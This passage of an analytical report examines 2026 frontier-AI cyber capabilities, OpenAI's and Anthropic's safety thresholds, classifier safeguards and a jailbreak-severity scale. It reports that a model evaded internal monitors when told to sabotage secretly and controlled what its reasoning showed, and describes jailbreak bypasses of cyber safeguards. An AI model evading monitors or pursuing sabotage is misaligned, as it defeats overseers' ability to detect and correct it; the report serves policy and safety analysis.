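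Better evidence came three months after the release, in the British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute built a new cyber range modelled on a company's network. Unlike most ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker to find, and its design had undergone a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra broke through in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

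The models had to work out their own way in, which fits the end-to-end condition fairly well. Whether their strategies were "novel" depends on how the word is read, as in the Berkeley proposal, because a new route through a network can consist entirely of familiar techniques. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

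OpenAI seems to have relied on the zero-day condition, since its summary describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The framework's test is stricter, requiring exploits of every severity in critical systems with no human intervention at all. On a strict reading, the evidence available on 1 September fell slightly short of that test. OpenAI seems to have declared the threshold met too early, which is safer than declaring it too late.

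### What the framework required

If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had specified none in April 2025, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that month's version, pointed out. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

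From 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the changes. Staff had to run Astra in isolated environments with limited network access. Automated monitors examined all its activity involving tools, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). If a monitor raised its most serious alarm, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

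The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It links this pause mainly to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the delay can't be attributed entirely to the threshold.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. The company could argue that it had set out the necessary controls in August, so it had already met the condition for ending a halt when it confirmed the rating. But it published no Critical standard that outsiders could compare with those controls. It released a summary of its internal safeguards report and withheld details that might help attackers.

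The clause is also weaker than it first appears, because it stops development only until the company writes a standard and meets it. The company decides how demanding that standard is, so a halt could last anywhere from a few hours to a year.

The update hadn't appeared before Astra reached the threshold either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI's September documents still used the 2025 thresholds. The framework said only that OpenAI "expected" to make the update, so OpenAI didn't quite break a promise, but it was still writing its rules for Critical models while already developing one.

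### The safeguards at release

OpenAI publicised Astra's refusal rate more than any other safeguard figure. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training, to check that the improvement was general.

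A refusal rate of 91.5 percent would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten jailbreaks would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI ran this test without its other safeguards. If a separate filter stopped 95 percent of the jailbreaks that got past the model, the chance over ten attempts would fall to about 4 percent, and OpenAI might ban the account before the tenth. The 4 percent figure holds only if the two layers fail independently, and a clever jailbreak might defeat both.

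Results on less contrived requests were more mixed. OpenAI scores the safety of cyber responses from 0 to 1. Astra scored 0.970 on conversations from real use, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983, and 0.997 on OpenAI's more realistic simulations of agents at work, slightly above Sol's 0.985.

Restricted access probably does more than refusals to keep the most dangerous abilities from criminals. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to create a demonstration exploit, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Defenders need such exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. The difference shows how much the safeguards withhold and how much protection depends on the vetting. OpenAI began the programme with a small group of testers and planned to expand it. Daybreak Blue users got full answers to only 3.5 percent of a broader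 set of cyber requests, which included work outside the programme's purpose.

OpenAI and four outside firms also tried to break the safeguards. The outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them.

The least reassuring finding is that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information, and the model is better at controlling what that reasoning shows. In one test with reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors.

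Monitors with access to Astra's actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. But the monitors run alongside the model, so it can do damage before they intervene. They also don't cover one developer interface, on which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

### Whether the threshold worked

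The best argument that the threshold worked is that OpenAI wrote it in 2025 and acted differently because of it in 2026. OpenAI had an unfinished flagship model and strong competitors, but it still announced that the model might be too dangerous for its existing controls. It then delayed research, used a lot of computing power for monitoring and withheld the most advanced cyber functions from most customers. It also published test results that made its model look alarming.

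Some of it might have happened anyway, since the July break-in had already forced OpenAI to improve its security. The threshold's own effect is clearest in the measures that began on 7 August, such as monitoring every use of Astra with tools, not just its training and tests.

Critics can reply that the release came 27 days after the first warning and two days after the company confirmed the rating. Fadilpašić (2026) made this point in the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, writing that OpenAI "releases it anyway". Speed alone doesn't prove that the safeguards were poor. The Critical threshold, like the Seoul commitments, allows a release with adequate safeguards.

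The more serious problem is that OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were adequate. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but no outsider can. Irregular and the red-teaming firms supplied evidence but had no vote.

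OpenAI also did not commit in advance to a result that would have stopped the release. The framework's standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it sets no figure for this. If Astra had refused 80 percent of jailbreaks instead of 91.5 percent, nothing in the text would have required the company to wait. OpenAI did publish provisional pass marks for its tests of Critical biological capability, such as 0.600 on one test, so it could presumably do something similar for cyber safeguards.

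The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra rests on the quality of its safeguards and doesn't use this exception. But OpenAI could be tempted to use it if a competitor released a powerful open-weight model, since almost any safeguards would be stronger than that model's.

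The evidence so far suggests that the threshold worked well as a warning, but it is doubtful whether it works as a limit. It may be less useful as a warning from now on, because the framework has no level above Critical. A successor that could break into ten times as many systems as Astra would get the same label, and whether OpenAI paused again would depend only on the company's judgement of its safeguards.

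## Anthropic's Mythos models and a policy without a cyber threshold

Four months before OpenAI had to judge Astra, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic held the model back even though, unlike OpenAI, it had no written threshold for such capabilities.

### How cyber left the policy

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Cyber was the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation but had no threshold yet. The entry described a model able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

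Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold because it didn't yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards should go with it. It also thought that by the time models had the relevant cyber abilities, the value of those abilities to defenders might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. In the meantime, it promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider giving access in tiers or phases. It planned to settle the threshold in a later version of the policy.

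Instead, version 3.0 dropped the entry on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
- A misaligned AI system has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
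- A model can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

None of these is about people who use a model to attack computers. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a later version.

The policy still covers computer security at length, but mostly as a way to protect Anthropic's models from theft. A model's hacking skill could count towards the misalignment threshold, because a model that can break out of its test environment has more opportunities for sabotage. But none of the four thresholds covers a criminal who uses an obedient model to spread ransomware.

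Anthropic hasn't stated why it removed cyber. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have concluded that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. That would fit version 3.4, which defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". But a few months later, Anthropic's example of the worst kind of jailbreak was one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banking systems. That sounds a lot like destabilisation, so the definition alone doesn't explain why cyber was removed.

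The blogger thezvi offered a less charitable guess in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wondering whether Anthropic had dropped cyber because its models would have exceeded any limit it tested for. OpenAI and Google had both kept cyber as a core test.

The timing also looks suspicious. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the day version 3.0 took effect, and it already expected the model to be unusually capable in general. But it hasn't disclosed when it learned how good the model was at hacking, so the timing doesn't prove much.

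### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, says in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low under the policy's categories.

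Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Automated monitors looked for misuse but didn't block anything, so that defenders could do work that resembles an attack. Anthropic had said in version 2.2 that it would consider roughly this kind of tiered access.

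The older tests had become too easy to show how capable Mythos Preview was. It solved every challenge in one set of capture-the-flag exercises, but so had its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 67 percent.

In a harder test, the models had to develop working exploits from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview achieved at least partial control in 84 percent of attempts and full control in 72.4 percent, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the system card's cyber chapter that includes figures from its charts. Opus 4.6 achieved at least partial control in 15.2 percent.

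Mythos Preview was very good at recognising which flaws were worth pursuing, but nearly all of its full successes relied on the same two. When the testers removed those two easy flaws, the model still got at least partial control in 85.2 percent of attempts, but full control in only 4.4 percent. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so an exploit that worked in the test would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

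Outside testers got similarly mixed results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private cyber ranges from start to finish, and it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could carry out an end-to-end attack on a small company network with weak security and no active defenders. It failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way to escape a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. Anthropic treats these results as a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

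Even so, Mythos Preview would probably have matched the description in version 2.2. With little human guidance, it found zero-days in open-source and commercial software and often turned them into working exploits. If Anthropic had turned that description into a threshold, it would have had to decide whether the model had crossed it and explain the answer publicly.

### The disputed reporting duty

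Some critics argue that Anthropic broke one of the new policy's rules. Under version 3.0, when the company publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, it had to publish a discussion of how that model changed its risk assessment. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic published its risk discussion of Mythos on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* points out that launch partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Anthropic seems to have treated the April release as a public deployment, although only selected organisations got access. The same piece argues that there is no principled reason to count a release to 40 more organisations but not the earlier release to the launch partners, whose products run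 much of the internet.

The case on internal use is weaker. Staff had been using the model for 42 days by 7 April, but the 30-day period began when Anthropic "determined" that the model was risky enough, and the policy set no deadline for determining this. The critic concludes that Anthropic probably broke the first rule and that it is unclear whether it broke the second. The critic mostly considers the affair a worrying sign about whether the company can follow its own checklist.

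Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly. Its later revisions haven't settled the matter, because version 3.4 still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for the determination.

The lapse probably made little difference for cyber risk. The required discussion had to cover only the risks in the policy's thresholds, which did not include cyber risk, so under any reading of the rule Anthropic could have published it in March without mentioning hacking.

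### One model under two names

Anthropic next released one model in two versions, on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both reports that Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's best ordinary model, at skills such as exploit development, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

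Fable 5 relies mainly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers. If a classifier detects a forbidden cyber task, Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. As long as the classifiers work, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and so adds little to what attackers could already get.

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a capability threshold would apply equally to both, as it would to the two ways of releasing Larch. Someone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos.

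Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

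Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By that measure, the bypass gave attackers no uplift. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

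Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, because getting past a filter doesn't by itself make a bypass dangerous. In June the two sides had no agreed way to judge how much a given bypass mattered, so the government had no obvious point at which to act and Anthropic had no standard to appeal to.

Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement since then. It limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, although the model's capabilities also power a security product available to all Anthropic's enterprise customers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they again share one underlying model, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version.

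### Four classes of request

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers are supposed to distinguish. These categories are closer to a written cyber threshold than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but they classify requests rather than models.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, evading security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
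| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
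| Benign | Debugging, patching, responding to incidents, analysing malware | Allow |

Some prohibited requests are useful to defenders. Security teams regularly practise evading their own security software, for example. Anthropic prohibits these tasks because it thinks they help attackers much more. High-risk requests are part of ordinary professional security work, but it is rarely clear from the text of a request whether it is legitimate, so Anthropic reserves this work for vetted users.

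The classifiers block many low-risk requests because Anthropic builds in what it calls a safety margin. It sets them to stop some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wider margin can block many more legitimate requests. Suppose users send a million security-related requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifiers catch 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly block 2 percent of the others. With a wide one, they catch 99 percent and wrongly block 10 percent. The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests a day, but it also blocks about 80,000 more legitimate ones, or 2,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That may be justified if one of the 40 would have led to a disaster, but may not be if users could have got all 40 answers from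 another model.

The boundary between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding depends on other companies' models. Suppose Fable can find 100 flaws in a piece of software, and other widely available models can find 60 of them. Finding the remaining 40 is high-risk. If a new open-weight model can find 85 of the 100, only 15 are still high-risk, although Fable hasn't changed and nobody has patched anything. Each release like Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore gives Anthropic a reason to loosen its restrictions. A good argument for doing so is that refusing to help defenders find a flaw that attackers can already find protects nobody. But this rule has no upper limit, which is the same weakness as Moonshot's rule for publishing weights.

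### Rating jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale at the same time. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, partly so that companies and governments can describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

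Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

If a jailbreak adds nothing on the first question, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, but not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and one that produces a simple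 attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

The fourth question can understate the risk from well-funded attackers. A technique that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero on that question because few people could obtain it, but those few are likely to include the most capable state hacking groups. The power to raise a rating could correct for this if the assessors know that such a group has the technique.

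### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component used by an enormous number of programs, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to identify the flaw at that time, when no other tool could. That jailbreak would get a serious rating because it would be a major gain for an attacker. A jailbreak that gets a model to identify Log4Shell today would be rated zero, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so an attacker would gain nothing.

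This makes sense for rating a single jailbreak. It also explains why Anthropic thought the Amazon finding was minor, since other models could do the same work.

The example could mislead if applied to a whole model, though. Identifying Log4Shell no longer helps an attacker, but the ability to discover such a flaw unaided is as useful as it was in 2021, because today's software contains other serious flaws that nobody has found. A developer that tested its model only on old vulnerabilities could record many zero-gain results and miss a dangerous skill. Tests on unknown flaws, such as OpenAI's tests of Astra, avoid this problem.

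Old flaws also remain useful to attackers wherever owners haven't patched them. A jailbroken model that only names one of these flaws adds nothing, but a model that quickly produces a reliable exploit for it could help an attacker who lacked one. Assessors therefore have to check whether a working exploit is already available, not just a description of the flaw.

A threshold that moves with public knowledge measures uplift well at one moment, but over time it risks the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues warned about. A fixed threshold can become too strict. If Anthropic had set one in 2021 at the ability to identify Log4Shell, it would now be restricting something that free scanners can do.

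### Judgement without a written threshold

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is the best evidence for relying on flexible judgement. No rule required the company to keep its most capable model off the market, but it did so for about two months, until it had stronger safeguards. OpenAI, which had a written threshold, released Astra two days after confirming that the model had crossed it. Anthropic also published some of its plans in advance. In April it wrote that future generally available models would block prohibited requests and most high-risk ones, and Fable 5 did so in June.

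In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy, defends flexibility in general terms. He argues that AI changes too quickly for a company to know which commitments will still make sense in a few years, and that a badly chosen commitment can divert safety staff from more important work and encourage people to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose. He also describes a wide grey zone in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

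The mixed results for Mythos Preview show that cyber has a grey zone too. Thresholds can also distort a company's assessment of its own models. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

But removing the threshold doesn't remove that incentive, because a company still loses money when it withholds a model. It also leaves outsiders without a standard for checking the company's decision. As thezvi puts it, "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust". Anthropic hasn't stated how capable a model would have to be for the company to withhold it again, or how well Fable's classifiers have to work for it to stay on sale. The jailbreak scale also has no level at which Anthropic promises to withdraw a model. For the most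 severe jailbreaks, it promises only to start deploying countermeasures immediately.

Mythos Preview was also a fairly easy case, because its cyber abilities improved so much at once that nobody at the company could overlook the change. If the improvement had been gradual, there might never have been an obvious moment to stop, and a written threshold would have been more useful.

Leaving cyber out of the policy also affects who decides whether to go ahead. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Anthropic used a version of this argument to defend Fable 5 in June. But the policy doesn't require risk reports to cover cyber offence, so the company could probably rely on the argument for a future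 Fable model without needing approval from either body.

Anthropic could fix this with a threshold that still left it free to choose between a release like Glasswing, one like Fable and a full release. It could restore the description from version 2.2 and promise that, whenever a model met it, the company would publish a cyber risk assessment and get the board's approval before giving anyone outside access. Under such a rule, the launch partners could not have started using Mythos Preview weeks before the public knew what it could do.

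## Whether attack is outpacing defence

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, which gave some defenders time to fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. The delay helps only if defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers' tools improve. The Berkeley pace threshold depends on the same comparison.

### The argument that attack is winning

The argument has four steps:

1. AI models get much better at finding and exploiting flaws every few months.
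2. Attackers start using the better models soon after they appear.
3. Defenders have to find each flaw, write a patch and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that somebody missed.
4. The organisations that do this work change their budgets, staff and rules much more slowly than AI companies release models.

The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 support the first two steps. The third was true long before AI, so it can't by itself explain why the balance would change. The fourth matters most because defenders can use the better models too, and the argument works only if there is some reason they would benefit less.

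In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a reason why AI may help attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his point that an attacker's AI tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often gives no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker very little harm, whereas a bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon cited security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones.

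Chismon's argument gives a persuasive reason to expect defenders to be slow when they work on live systems, such as when installing patches or cutting off a suspicious user. It is much less persuasive for finding flaws in source code, because a software company that runs a model on its own code gets the same clear signal as an attacker, and a failed attempt does it just as little harm.

### What "outpacing" could mean

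Attack could outpace defence in at least three senses. Attackers' abilities might improve faster than defenders'. Organisations might spend longer exposed, meaning that they haven't yet installed the patch for a flaw that attackers can already exploit. Or the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organisations might widen, even if the best-defended ones stay safe.

Suppose attackers need 30 days after a patch comes out to build a working exploit for the flaw. A company that takes 20 days to install the patch is never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 19 days. If the company then halves its patching time to 10 days, it is still exposed for 9 days.

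| Attackers' time to a working exploit | Company's time to patch | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | 0 days |
| 1 day | 20 days | 19 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 9 days |
| 1 hour | 10 days | just under 10 days |

In this example, attackers became 30 times faster and then 24 times faster again, while the company only doubled its speed. The 24-fold improvement hardly mattered, because once attackers need only a day, getting faster can add at most one more day of exposure. Each day the company saves still reduces exposure by a full day. Exposure could therefore shrink even if attackers kept improving at a much faster rate than defenders.

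Zero-days are worse because attackers have the exploit before there is a patch. If they find a flaw 60 days before the patch comes out, a company that takes 10 days to install patches is exposed for 70 days and can remove only the last 10 by patching faster. Defenders have to find the flaw earlier to remove the other 60.

The gap between organisations can widen even when a typical company does well. Suppose a bank installs patches in 5 days and a small clinic takes 60. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a vulnerability, the bank has no exposure and the clinic is exposed for 30 days. If attackers' time falls to one day, the bank is exposed for 4 days and the clinic for 59. If the bank then buys AI tools that cut its patching time to one day, its exposure returns to zero, while the clinic's is still nearly double what it was. A survey of large banks would not show this change.

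### How quickly attack is improving

Much of the best public evidence on attack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One of its measures is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 80 percent reliability and estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

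In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Models would take two years to go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks at the slower rate, and about 14 months at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use these tasks to find its limits.

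These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on only some of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It also capped the amount of text each model could process, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do. Still, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, and other measurements are similar. AISI calculates from METR's results that the time horizon for general software work has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found that offensive ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

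AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an entire operation. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps and take data from a protected internal database. AISI scores progress by nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

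AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of the range. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI later built Zero Energy, the harder range that OpenAI's two Astra models have since beaten.

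| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that ran to the end |
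| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The later version of Mythos Preview was probably better than the earlier one. It had 6 completions in ten attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. Luck could easily explain that difference, but the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Anthropic had not released a new model in between. A developer that tests an early version and then keeps training could therefore publish a result that is already out of date.

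The cost of a successful attack has also fallen quickly. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks later, cut both the time and the cost by more than 60 percent, to 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

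Open-weight models can be cheaper still. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. But more attempts help only if a model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's model did not get as far through The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older, so 71 attempts might all have stopped well short of the end.

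AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to last. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" its new tests at the first attempt, Constantin reports. However, AISI can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Nobody can therefore use the result to extend the doubling trend. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the jump from no completions to twelve may exaggerate how suddenly the ability arrived.

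### Networks with nobody watching

No live defenders took part in any of these tests. The Last Ones had no defensive tools, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI agent responded to alerts.

Live defenders could change the results a great deal, because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it. If they had a 3 percent chance of spotting and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, a model that would otherwise always finish would finish 38 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance at each step, it would finish only 3 percent of the time. A modest difference in a security team's alertness could matter more than the difference between two generations of models. Faster attacks reduce the defenders' advantage, since an attack that takes five hours leaves less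 time to respond than one that takes two days.

A mistake in setting up Zero Energy's network also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but AISI considers that they effectively began with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a well-built network, but weak evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

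The testers had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems had only the patches available before September 2026. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the systems were at least ten weeks behind those of a company that patched promptly. But the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in than they would at most companies.

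AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could all improve the models' results. That is fair for networks like this one, but the models could do worse in a real company, where defenders might be monitoring the network.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in cyber capability since April, and that claim is well supported. But the cyber ranges measure only attack, and there is no equivalent series for defence, such as one tracking how long a typical security team takes to detect and remove an intruder. The evidence therefore can't show whether attack is improving faster than defence.

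### What defenders have found and fixed

The figures for defence are mostly counts of flaws found or fixed. Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Richard Horne, who leads Britain's NCSC, said in November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project (the core of the Linux operating system) had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

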